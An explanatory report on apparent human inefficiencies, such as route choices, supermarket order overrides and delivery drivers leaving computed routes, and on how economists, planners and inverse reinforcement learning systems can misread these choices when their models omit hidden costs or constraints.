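# Apparent human inefficiencies that reflect hidden constraints, norms and costs

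## Why a sensible choice can look like a mistake

People often don't make the choice that an economist, a planner or an optimising program would calculate to be best for them. Researchers in economics, operations management and machine learning study these choices and disagree about how many are errors. Sometimes the person made a mistake, and sometimes the calculation left out something the person has to pay for, avoid or obey. In this report, the *benchmark model* is the calculation of the best choice that an observer uses to judge behaviour, and a *deviation* is a choice that differs from the benchmark model's result.

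A commuter in a country that drives on the right might have two routes to work. The short one takes 20 minutes, including the wait to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no signal. The other takes 23 minutes and avoids the turn. She drives the longer one every day, which adds 690 minutes, or eleven and a half hours, over a year of 230 working days. A planner who counts only minutes would call all of that waste. But if she would willingly drive four extra minutes to avoid the strain and risk of the turn, the short route is equivalent to 24 minutes for her, and a planner who talks her into taking it makes her worse off by the equivalent of a minute a day. If avoiding the turn is worth less than three minutes to her, the planner is right that the longer route is wasteful.

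Her driving is the same in both calculations; only the benchmark model differs. "Inefficient" always means inefficient under some benchmark model, and people revise these models. Google's navigation app Waze used to direct Los Angeles drivers into unprotected left turns so often that LAist, a local news site, called it probably the users' main complaint. *Google's Waze Is Helping Drivers Avoid Left-Hand Turns* (Korosec, 2016) reports that in June 2016 the company added a setting, on by default, that routes drivers around difficult intersections when possible. Waze may still use the turn if the way round is significantly longer. The engineers had in effect added a penalty for difficult turns, so a detour that counted as a deviation before the change could become the recommended route.

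Turning left does carry a risk. *Characterizing Navigational Changes in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease* cites a crash study in which 22.2% of crashes involved left turns and 1.2% right turns. Drivers probably do not turn left often enough to explain that gap. For *Turns and downturns in aging drivers*, Hardt, Basulto-Elias and colleagues (2026) put sensors in the cars of older people around Omaha, Nebraska, and counted 109,904 left turns and 106,627 right turns.

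Still, a plausible cost may not be the right explanation. In *An Empirical Study of the Deviation Between Actual and Shortest-Travel-Time Paths*, Tang, Levinson and Cheng used GPS records of 124 car trips from home to work in Minneapolis–St. Paul. Only 35 trips closely followed the fastest route, and more than half of the 124 took over five minutes longer than the fastest route would have. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark, because the commercial speed data behind it left out parking and slightly overstated speeds. For the rest, they offer eleven conjectures, including misjudged travel times, a liking for attractive roads and a wish for some buffer between work and home. Avoiding turns is a poor general explanation, because trips with more turns exceeded the fastest time by more. The four-minute turn may explain one woman's route, but that would need to be checked.

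### What could explain a deviation

The commuter might be making random errors. Researchers usually model these with *noisy rationality* (also called Boltzmann rationality), which assumes that people's choices are partly random but that they choose better options more often. A rationality parameter sets how reliably they do so, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. This model fits a driver who occasionally takes a worse route, but it fits the commuter very badly, because if she preferred the short route even slightly, she would take it more than half the time.

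A systematic bias pushes her choice in the same direction every day. Perhaps she remembers waiting six minutes for a gap one morning, and has believed ever since that the short route is slower.

The strain of the turn would be an *unmodelled cost*, something the person bears or avoids that the benchmark model leaves out. One kind, the *safety margin*, is easy to miss because it has no visible benefit on most days. It is distance, stock, time or duplication kept in reserve against a rare bad outcome. Tang and colleagues describe a road that averages 20 minutes but takes 60 on one unpredictable day a week. Someone who must not be late may sensibly prefer a road that always takes 30, though a planner who compares averages will judge it the worse choice.

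A *hidden constraint* is a limit that the person respects and the observer does not know about. The commuter may drive a company car whose insurer forbids left turns at junctions without traffic lights. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how to behave, which others enforce through approval, disapproval or penalties. Residents along the short route may glare at drivers who use their street as a cut-through.

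Or she may know that a school crossing holds up the shorter route at a quarter past eight, when she drives, which makes the longer route quicker. People cannot always report such knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people show in their actions but cannot fully state. The Omaha study comes close to an example. Hardt and colleagues found that drivers with greater cognitive decline turned left slightly less often (each step on a four-step scale was associated with about 2% lower odds), yet older drivers rarely report avoiding left turns when researchers ask. An interview would have missed the habit, though the sensor data do not show whether drivers cannot describe it or merely do not mention it.

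When a worker departs from a software recommendation, an observer may not be able to tell whether the worker knew something the software didn't or failed to follow it for another reason. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a study of packing workers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, calls the first case an *information deviation*. It calls the second a *complexity deviation*, in which the worker cannot carry out the recommendation exactly, dislikes doing so or chooses not to. The packers departed from the computed instructions on 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing down. The researchers predicted which packages workers would move to a larger box and adjusted the recommendation for those in advance, rather than enforcing the original instructions. In a randomised trial, the rate of switching to larger boxes on those packages fell from 29.5%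 to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

The explanations predict different behavior when circumstances change. For example, the city might install a left-turn arrow at the commuter's junction, road works might add 15 minutes to her detour, or the detour might close for a week and then reopen.

| Explanation | New left-turn arrow | Detour grows by 15 minutes | Detour shut for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
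| Random error | No change | Slips become rarer | No lasting change |
| Systematic bias (she thinks the short route is slower) | No change | Switches only if she now thinks the detour is slower still | Discovers the truth and stays on the short route |
| Unmodelled cost (strain of the turn) | Switches | Switches | Goes back to the detour |
| Hidden constraint (insurer's rule) | Switches | Keeps to the detour | Finds a third way, then goes back |
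| Norm (residents' disapproval) | No change | Switches if the delay is worse than the disapproval | Goes back to the detour |
| Private information (school crossing) | No change | Switches | Goes back to the detour |

These are tendencies. A week of practice might make the turn less frightening, and the shrinking of a real cost would then look like a bias. Some pairs of explanations need a further test. For example, comparing term time with school holidays would separate the effect of the crossing from that of the residents.

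Economists have been slow to run such tests. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, reviewed research on consumers who lose money by ignoring available information. They distinguish frictions, such as the cost of searching or switching, from mental gaps, such as wrong beliefs, and show that most highly cited papers assume one mechanism or lump several together. They argue that the distinction matters a great deal for a policy that removes a particular obstacle, but less for one that strongly steers people to the better option. Even steering requires knowing which option is better, however, and a cost the model omits can reverse the answer.

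### What a learning system can get wrong about a person

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring people's goals from their behaviour. AI safety researchers are interested in it because machines might use it to learn human values, which can't be observed directly, from widely recorded behaviour. The usual version assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people pursue their goals rationally but make random errors, so it treats any behaviour the inferred goal doesn't explain as noise.

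Suppose such a system has the commuter's trips as data and assumes that travel time is the only thing she could care about. If its designers allow for the possibility that she likes travel time, the best fit is that she enjoys long drives. If they assume she dislikes it, the best fit is that she picks routes at random. Both explanations are false, and the system can't find the true one because it isn't among the model's hypotheses. This problem is called *misspecification*, and more data may not help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proof that when demonstrators are slightly mistaken about the objective, the inferred goal has a bias that no number of further demonstrations removes.

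In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans write that an observer can misunderstand which actions are open to a person, what information the person has, and what their long-term plans are. An observer who wrongly believes that an action is available may conclude that the person strongly wants to avoid it. Such an observer would think that the commuter with the strict insurer hates left turns.

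People may pursue an option that isn't available or miss one that is, and an observer who overlooks what they know can misread their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she has full knowledge will infer that she wanted a walk. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated a walker who settles for a fast-food shop because she has not noticed that she could walk through a building to reach her favourite bakery. A program that inferred only her preferences concluded, with confidence, that she liked the fast food better. A program that also inferred what she had noticed correctly identified her preference for the bakery, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's.

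The person may also know more than the observer. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. Both choices are correct. If the dataset omits blood pressure, an observer using standard methods may conclude that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

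Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99% of days. A system that models her plan but gets a few details wrong may score lower, so training on predictive accuracy can select the wrong account of what she wants. A bias such as procrastination can also mislead a model. In their simulation, a procrastinator had nine days to finish a paper and did so on the last day. After six days, the model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper.

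A wrong inference does harm when somebody acts on it. Software that plans the commuter's day around the 20-minute route saves her three minutes but makes her take the turn, a burden nobody records. A hospital system built on the doctors' incomplete data could recommend Treatment B for everyone, including the quarter of patients who need A, and its designers would think they had removed an error. Chesterton's fence, the old rule that a reformer should find out why a practice exists before removing it, is meant to prevent such mistakes.

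### Reasons that fit anything

Treating a real mistake as a sensible choice is just as much a danger. Anyone can invent a hidden reason for almost any mistake, and the person who made it will often gladly agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that for any behaviour and any goal, some account of the person's reasoning connects the two. The commuter may want exactly the turns she makes and reason perfectly, or she may want the reverse and get everything backwards. Both accounts predict the same driving, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. Preferring the simpler account doesn't help either, because absurd accounts like these are among the simplest. Some assumption has to come from outside the behaviour. Benac and colleagues openly assume that the doctors' expertise can be trusted over the completeness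 of the records. That is reasonable for experienced clinicians, but it means nobody can cite the result as evidence that the clinicians were right.

An explanation that appeals to hidden reasons can be tested once its proponent says in advance which reasons are allowed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) reports a small demonstration. The researchers generated 100 simulated drives by a driver with limited attention, then searched for the mix of preferences, randomness and impatience that best reproduced them. The best mix still did not capture the driving, so in that scenario a set of unusual preferences could not explain the effects of the driver's limited attention.

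London's commuters faced a test of this kind in February 2014, when a strike closed 171 of the Underground's 270 stations for some or all of two days. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, followed 18,113 regular commuters through their travel cards. If the commuters had already found their best routes, they should have gone back to them when the stations reopened, and most did. But among those who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, people forced off their usual route were up to 5.4 percentage points more likely to end up on a different one than people who weren't. Those extra switchers had apparently been passing up a better journey before the strike.

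Looking for a better route takes effort, but Larcom and colleagues estimated that this would justify the old habit only if trying the most promising alternative for a single day cost a commuter more than £380. The estimate is rough and rests on an average saving of about 20 seconds a trip, but it stayed near £100 even when they assumed that commuters discount the future at 80% a year. They also found signs that commuters learned more from the strike where the Tube map distorts distances more, as one would expect if poor information had caused the mistake.

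If the commuters displaced by the strike had returned to their old routes at the same rate as everyone else, the case for a mistake would have been much weaker. A claim that someone has a good reason must also be open to contrary evidence. If the city puts in the left-turn arrow and the commuter still drives the long way round, the strain of the turn was not her reason for taking that route.

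## Supermarket managers who order earlier than the software advises

Many supermarket chains use software to propose each store's orders, and someone in the store can change a proposal before it goes out. The chain's records hold both the proposal and the person's choice for every item on every ordering day, so researchers can see each deviation from the software's benchmark. Retailers call these deviations overrides.

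The software starts from a sales forecast. Suppose a store sells about six jars of pasta sauce a day, and today's order has to cover the next four days. The forecast is 24 jars, and the software adds a safety margin of eight in case customers buy more than usual. The total, 32, is the *reorder point*. If the store has only 25 jars, counting those already on order, it needs seven more. The warehouse ships sauce in cases of 12, so the software proposes ordering one case.

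The size of the margin depends on how the software weighs the cost of holding stock against the cost of an empty shelf. For food that spoils, the textbook calculation is the *newsvendor model*. If each missed sale of a ready meal loses €3 of profit and each unsold meal costs €1, the store should stock enough to meet demand on 3/(3+1), or 75%, of occasions. Beyond that point, extra meals cost more in waste than they earn. Neither calculation includes the time staff spend shelving the goods.

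### The work of filling shelves

Store managers seem to count that time. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) used orders, shipments and till records for 19,417 item–store combinations (one product in one store) across five stores of a supermarket chain. The managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, ordering more than the software proposed on quiet days and less on busy ones. Under a model that counts only stock and lost sales, this looks like small but regular waste, because goods arrive days before the store needs them.

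Several product features predicted which orders managers would bring forward: case size relative to the item's average sales, available shelf space, the variety of similar products, the uncertainty of demand, and the error in the expected pattern of sales over the week. If managers were making random mistakes, we wouldn't expect case size to predict them. Case size and shelf space affect how much work a delivery creates, because staff have to carry whatever doesn't fit on the shelf to the back room and handle it again later. An item is more likely to sell out before the next delivery when demand is uncertain or the weekly sales pattern is badly predicted. Variety also matters to sales, because retailers tend to offer many versions of a product when customers won't readily accept a substitute.

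Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on the software by considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the software left out. According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade news site, other research by Rob Broekmeulen, one of the five authors, found that handling was among the most expensive parts of the supply chain.

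This unmodelled cost can change the best order. Suppose a store needs four more cases of tinned tomatoes before the weekend. It can take them on Tuesday, which is quiet, or on Friday, its busiest delivery day. Each case costs 10 cents a day to hold, so taking all four on Tuesday adds €1.20 over three days. Shelving a case on Tuesday costs 75 cents in wages. On Friday the aisles are crowded and some staff are on overtime, so shelving a case costs €1.50.

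| Cost of four cases | Tuesday delivery | Friday delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Holding stock for three extra days | €1.20 | €0.00 |
| Shelving | €3.00 | €6.00 |
| Total | €4.20 | €6.00 |

In a model that counts only stock costs, Friday is cheaper by €1.20. With wages included, Tuesday is cheaper by €1.80, and it stays cheaper as long as shelving a case costs over 30 cents more on Friday than on Tuesday. But if the shelf has room for only one of the four cases on Tuesday, staff must put the other three in the back room and bring them out later. That adds 75 cents for each of the three and raises Tuesday's total to €6.45, which is more than Friday's, so the manager should wait.

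Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the software's proposed orders according to patterns in the managers' decisions. The idea goes back to the management scholar Edward Bowman, who argued in 1963 that experienced managers respond to the right things on average but inconsistently, so a rule fitted to their past decisions can do better than they do. The new method spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar average number of days of stock.

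That result alone does not prove why the managers ordered early, since any rule that moves orders off peak days will spread the work more evenly. The pattern across products is better evidence of their reasons, but it does not show whether they gave each cost the right weight. Van Donselaar and colleagues note that managers' incentives may differ from the software's objective, and a manager who is responsible for the wage bill but not for the stock could easily order early too often.

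Planners can also build early ordering into the software. Ten Hagen (2022), in *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, did this for a large Dutch retail chain whose distribution centre had too much work on some days and too little on others. With the chain's data, bringing store orders forward halved the centre's capacity shortage without major problems in the stores. Keeping more stock in the back rooms could cut the shortage by 70%, but store staff would have to move more goods twice.

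*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a talk about another field experiment, treats a very similar habit as bias. The managers in that experiment postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it didn't. They may have been shifting work, as van Donselaar and colleagues found, or they may have been using poor judgement. To tell which, one would have to check whether the rushed orders arrived on quiet days.

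### Cuts that empty the shelf

Cutting the software's proposed order just after an item has sold out is harder to defend. Özdemir and Tenhiälä found this habit in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* (*Manufacturing & Service Operations Management*), a study of 472 packaged meats and chilled ready meals over 12 weeks in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. Staff cut the proposed order in 15% of cases (1,370 of 9,361) when the item had not run out in the previous week, and in 21% (410 of 1,982) when it had.

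Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute the extra cuts to *censorship bias*, the tendency to treat sales as demand even when the product sold out. Suppose a store has ten lasagnes and sells the last one at noon. The records show ten sales, though perhaps 18 customers wanted a lasagne that day. Software can estimate the missed sales from how quickly the lasagnes sold that morning and propose 18 for the next day. An employee who remembers selling ten expects eight of those to go to waste, so she orders 12, and the store sells out again by the afternoon.

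*Anchoring* can produce the same cut. People who anchor on the usual order judge a proposal by comparing it with that amount, so a large one looks excessive whether or not the item has just sold out. The two biases can also coincide, because software that accounts for lost sales proposes more after a stockout. Özdemir and Tenhiälä therefore estimated both effects together. A recent stockout raised the likelihood of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, against a base rate of 8.6% across all ordering decisions, including those where the software proposed nothing. Anchoring was the stronger predictor. Staff were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to cut a proposal for twice the usual order than one for the usual amount.

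Cuts that followed a stockout did more damage, however. Özdemir and Tenhiälä estimate that the item then had a 37% chance of running out again, compared with 15% after a cut with no recent stockout. The cut doesn't explain all of this gap, because an item that has run out once is more likely to run out again. In a second statistical model, a recent stockout raised the risk by 6.5 percentage points when staff left the proposal unchanged and by 22.2 points when they cut it.

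Özdemir and Tenhiälä tested several more charitable explanations. One was that the software overestimates lost sales and staff were correcting it, so the researchers made their own forecasts to compare with its proposals. Staff did cut more when the proposal exceeded the forecast, but a recent stockout still made a cut more likely. This effect remained after the researchers accounted for earlier increases in the order, recently spoiled stock and the day of delivery. The delivery day also affected cuts, so these employees may have been thinking about handling work as well.

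One result fits censorship bias less well. When Özdemir and Tenhiälä counted only stockouts from the past day or two, staff were no more likely than usual to cut the order. The researchers attribute this to people being careful while the empty shelf is fresh in their minds. That is plausible, but the theory would be stronger if it didn't need this extra assumption.

Whatever its cause, the habit doesn't justify banning cuts altogether. In data from two other stores a year later, only 154 of the staff's 842 cuts led to a stockout. Özdemir and Tenhiälä used these data to simulate three narrower rules. They used the average cut, eight units, to separate small cuts from large ones.

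| Cuts that the rule blocks | Number blocked | Blocked cuts that had led to a stockout | Change in profit | Change in holding cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit per unit averages 4.14 times the estimated holding cost, so a 1% rise in profit offsets a rise of about 4% in holding cost. By that measure, blocking small cuts loses money and blocking large ones is barely profitable. Blocking the cuts that follow a stockout brings in slightly more than four times what it costs.

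Even so, 77 of those 128 suspect cuts reduced stock without emptying the shelf, and some of the employees who made them may have known that demand was about to fall. Özdemir and Tenhiälä suggest that a warning might be enough, since it would still let these employees make the cut. Nobody has tried either remedy in these stores, and the simulation assumes that a block would not lead staff to change their other orders.

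### Which overrides are worth keeping

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied when a company should let staff overrule its software. At the car spare parts retailer they studied, merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions. Overall, the overrides significantly reduced profitability, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones.

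A likely reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may have heard what customers are asking for. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* supports this with data from a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. They could make forecasts worse when they faced pressure from others in the business or had the wrong incentives.

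Limiting the number of overrides can make people choose them more carefully. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, ran a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese company that operates more than 59,000 smart vending machines. One group could not change the software's restocking decisions, a second could change them freely, and a third could make at most two cuts per machine. Unlimited overrides reduced inventory by 1.95% but also reduced sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides reduced inventory by 1.28% without reducing sales.

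Workers who were allowed only two cuts chose better products for them, so the company did not have to work out in advance which cuts were mistakes. Zhao and colleagues found the largest gains among experienced workers and on products with growing sales, which again suggests that some of the cuts drew on private information.

Taking the decision away from stores has its own drawback. Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023), in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, analysed two years of daily records from the 634 stores of the LCBO, Ontario's government-owned liquor retailer. Its headquarters suggests order quantities based on the previous week's sales, and store managers, who can see today's sales, make the final decision. Aguirregabiria and Guiton inferred from each manager's orders the costs of storage, ordering and running out of stock that would make those orders the best choice,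 a method close to inverse reinforcement learning.

The costs they inferred varied widely between stores, and features such as a store's size and location explained less than half of that variation. They interpret the rest as differences in how managers perceive costs, partly because it is correlated with the managers' education and experience. If those perceptions are wrong, correcting them would reduce inventory relative to sales by 21% and barely change how often items run out. But an awkward stockroom or a shortage of evening staff could produce the same ordering pattern, and then it would be a mistake to correct the managers, because they would be responding to a real cost.

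Aguirregabiria and Guiton also simulated a chain in which headquarters places every order. Ordering and storage costs fell by 23% on average, though by only 3.7% at the median store. Relying on week-old sales figures cost the chain nearly as much as it saved, so annual profit rose by just 2%, or $34 million.

Alibaba's original packing software chose boxes mainly to fill them well. To speed up packing in an experiment there, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* needed only to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, not why. The adjusted software would give the larger box both to a packer who finds a tight fit slow and to one who misjudges the fit. The same approach would backfire with censorship bias, where managers order too little because stockouts hide some of the demand. A company that adjusted its orders to match would have more empty shelves.

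Retailers and staff often disagree about why overrides happen. ReFED, an American food-waste organisation, points to workplace culture and human behaviour, according to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Ordering Still Needs Real Knowledge*, a columnist for the same trade publication lists information that a produce manager may have and the software may lack, such as news of sudden bad weather, the local harvest or a college festival that weekend. Each explanation could be right for different orders.

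Managers' adjustments can also depend on whether the software is labelled as AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers reacted more strongly to errors when the forecasts came from an AI system, and made larger adjustments when it performed poorly. A missing labour cost would not explain that difference, because filling a shelf takes the same work whichever program made the forecast.

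The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) describes a field experiment in which an algorithm advised Japanese vending-machine workers on which drinks to stock. Their employer rewarded them for higher sales, but they were unwilling to follow the advice, mainly, they said, because it meant extra work. That could be an excuse, so it would help to see what they do when the work gets easier.

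*Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) compared stores that received a recommendation system with stores in the same chain that did not. Managers with the system spent less time on ordering each day, reordered while they had more stock left, and ordered less at a time. Service levels improved by 2.9% with no additional inventory. Placing fewer, larger orders saves time when every order takes effort, so the old orders may have been a reasonable response to effort that the system later reduced. But the system also told managers what to order. To separate the two effects, the chain would have to give some stores a faster way to place orders without recommendations.

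## Delivery drivers who leave the computed route

A parcel driver can overrule software more often than a shop manager can, because she can change the plan at every stop. Her route usually comes from a program that solves some version of the *travelling salesman problem*, which is to find the order that visits each address once and returns to the depot in the least total time, given the travel time between every pair of addresses. A van may have 150 stops. In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) solved 1,107 real delivery routes exactly, in an average of 142 seconds each. By the same travel times, the drivers' actual routes were 12.9% longer, a difference of about 23 minutes per route.

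Those 23 minutes are either waste or the price of something the benchmark model omits.

### What the shortest tour leaves out

Amazon accepts that its routing models are incomplete. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, drivers often leave the company's computed routes because they know which roads are awkward, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops are convenient to serve together. A driver may also know that a gate stays locked until nine, that a shop takes deliveries only from the lane behind it, or that a customer is never home before five. Planners could add such facts if they had them, but according to MIT's *3 Questions*, an interview about delivery logistics, planning tools often relied on blanket assumptions because nobody had data on individual stops.

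The order of the parcels in the van can also affect which route is fastest. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) reports that an average Amazon route took 8.1 hours, with 3.6 spent travelling between stops and 4.5 at the stops. The shortest-tour benchmark minimises travel time and treats time at the stops as fixed, so it doesn't count any time a driver saves by visiting stops in an order that makes parcels easier to find.

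### Learning to copy good drivers

In 2021 Amazon and MIT ran a public competition to build the tacit knowledge of experienced drivers into route planning. Merchán and colleagues describe the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Contestants trained their programs on 6,112 of them, and Amazon kept the other 3,072 for final scoring. Amazon labelled 2,718 of the training routes as high quality, 3,292 as medium and 102 as low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity that it did not publish in detail. All the scoring routes were labelled high quality.

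The score measured how far a program's order of stops differed from the driver's. A perfect match scored 0, the shortest tour about 0.07 and a random order about 0.92. Contestants got no credit for finding a faster route than the driver's.

Cook and colleagues won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248, well ahead of the runners-up at 0.0353. Their program takes rules from past routes and then looks for a short tour that obeys them:

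1. **Keep each zone together.** Amazon divides a route into about 20 zones of roughly seven stops, and drivers usually finish one zone before starting another. The program adds a large penalty to every trip between zones, so a good tour makes as few of them as possible.
2. **Borrow the order of the zones.** For each new route, the program finds a past route from the same depot that shares many of its zones, giving extra weight to high-quality routes. If the earlier driver visited one zone before another, the new tour should do the same.
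3. **Use the zone labels.** One driver went through zones 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D, then came back through 2.3C, 2.2C and 2.1C, much as one mows a lawn. The program turns patterns like this into further rules.
4. **Search for a short tour.** Starting from a more or less random tour, the program repeatedly cuts it in three or four places and joins the pieces differently. It keeps a change only if the tour gets shorter and the total penalty for broken rules does not rise.

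JPT Optimization, the team's website, gives average travel times that show how much each part of the drivers' behaviour adds to the shortest tour.

| Tour | Travel time (minutes) | Added time (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 180.9 | – | 0.070 |
| Shortest that keeps zones together | 187.3 | 6.4 | 0.049 |
| Shortest that also follows the driver's zone order | 195.4 | 8.2 | 0.005 |
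| The driver's own tour | 204.2 | 8.7 | 0 |

A program that knew the driver's zone order would score almost perfectly even if it arranged the stops inside each zone by travel time alone. But the driver's tour takes 8.7 minutes longer than that program's, a difference that makes up more than a third of the extra time and that the score barely reflects. Most of those 8.7 minutes presumably come from choices within zones, where knowledge of parking, gates and side streets would matter most. Cook and colleagues could learn little about those choices, because the same stop or street seldom appears twice in the data.

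The zone rule may help drivers find parcels faster. Based on photographs that drivers had posted online, the team guessed that each bag in the van holds the parcels for one zone. A driver who finishes a zone can fold up the empty bag and find the next parcel quickly. Keeping zones together adds 6.4 minutes of driving, or about 2.6 seconds a stop, so the habit saves time overall if it cuts the time spent searching for parcels by more than that. If that guess is right, the extra driving results from the way Amazon packs its vans. Drivers would have less reason to take the longer tour if the company filled the bags in the order of the shortest one.

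Customers' delivery windows explain very little of why drivers leave the computed route. Based on estimated times, the drivers' tours missed 647 windows across about 163,000 stops. Tours that kept zones together but ignored the windows missed at most 695.

### Whether the drivers' way is better

Amazon's software gave the drivers planned routes, which they adjusted as they went. Amazon has not published those planned routes, so Cook and colleagues say it is hard to know how much their program recovered the drivers' behaviour rather than Amazon's planning.

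A competing method gives some reason to suspect the planning. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the next zone from the labels of the zones before it. The same label can refer to places in different cities, so a model of local knowledge should improve if it learns each place separately. Learning them separately made little difference in their early experiments, and they reached a score of 0.0374 without it. The model had therefore probably not learned local knowledge from the sequence of labels.

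Ghosh, Kuiper and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Global and Optimize Local*, found that past routes helped most in predicting which zone a driver would visit first. Near the end of a route, their program worked best when it ignored past routes and considered only the time needed to get back to the depot. Drivers may know something about where to begin, or they may just follow the plan's starting point.

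*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision making* (2026) improves on earlier ways of learning such rules by inferring how strongly drivers prefer to stay within groups of related zones. On the Amazon data this improved the score from 0.0633 to 0.0533, while a version that could learn only the cost of moving between pairs of zones improved it only to 0.0571. The paper also tests a simulated factory planner who never makes more than five products at one plant. A program that could not represent this hidden constraint gave equal weight to all three possible goals. When the researchers let it consider limits on the number of products, it recovered both the limit and the planner's main goal. They could verify this result because they had written the planner's rules, but for the drivers they could check only how closely the predicted routes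 resembled the real ones.

Dieter, Caron and Schryen argue in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* for treating a route's resemblance to the routes drivers take as a sign of quality. Drivers deviate partly because they know things and partly because of personal taste. Since tastes differ, they reason, a pattern that many drivers share is more likely to reflect knowledge. But drivers can also share a pattern because they have the same instruction, use the same loading system or make the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

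Amazon's quality labels help a little because they draw on productivity and customer satisfaction, but a high label doesn't show that the same van would have done worse on another route that day. The published data also omit the time at which drivers reached each stop. The 204 minutes in the table are an estimate based on average past travel times, so they don't show whether a driver saved time by avoiding a traffic jam.

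To measure the gain, a company would have to randomly assign vans to its usual routes or the learned ones, then compare total shift length, failed deliveries, parking fines and injuries. It should analyze every van in its assigned group, even if the driver ignored the route, because drivers may be more likely to follow a plan on easy days. A third group could drive the shortest tour with bags packed to match. If those drivers finished earliest, that would show that the zone rule is a sensible response to a bad way of packing.

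### Couriers in Shanghai

A study of couriers in Shanghai did measure time, and the couriers performed poorly. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used six months of records from the logistics company Cainiao, covering 1,733 couriers and over 1.4 million deliveries. They trained a model to predict travel speeds at different times of the week and used it to compute the fastest remaining route each time a courier chose a next stop. Their main analysis covers 54,390 routes of three to 19 stops.

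The couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. They did so 65% of the time when two parcels remained, where random choice would give 50%, and under 30% of the time when 14 or more remained. Distance influenced their choices most. Other things being equal, couriers were 1.65 times as likely to choose the computed stop as another, but this preference disappeared once the computed stop was 37% further away in both distance and time. They also preferred to clear stops at the edge of the remaining area first.

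Choosing nearby stops looks like a preference for quick wins. A courier who always takes the nearest stop can leave a few scattered addresses for the end and then spend a long time driving between them. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul still found the preference when they computed routes that minimised distance instead of time, so saving fuel doesn't seem to explain it.

The routes couriers chose had predicted times a median of 54% above the computed optimum. The mean was 91% above it because some routes were extremely long. Couriers also took a median of 51% longer than predicted to complete their chosen routes.

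If couriers had been avoiding traffic that the model didn't account for, the routes it rated worst should have gone better than predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul found no such correlation. This is good evidence against that explanation, but couriers may still have known other things that the model didn't include, such as when an office's reception desk is staffed. The data contain no details about customers or parcels that could reveal such knowledge.

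Experience helped couriers mostly by preventing them from choosing very slow routes. Couriers with more than 11 days of work chose routes with a median predicted time 54% above the optimum, compared with 55% for newer couriers, but the means were 83% and 125%. Experienced couriers also kept closer to the predicted time on the road, exceeding it by a median of 48%, compared with 72% for newer couriers.

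A few deviations might have been informed choices. Of all routes, 6.2% matched or beat the optimum computed at the start, including 11.5% of the shorter routes but only 0.18% of the longer ones. That count includes couriers who followed the computed order, which is easy to do by chance with three stops. In the evening rush hour, couriers favoured nearby stops even more. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest that they expected traffic jams and preferred a delivery they could be sure of.

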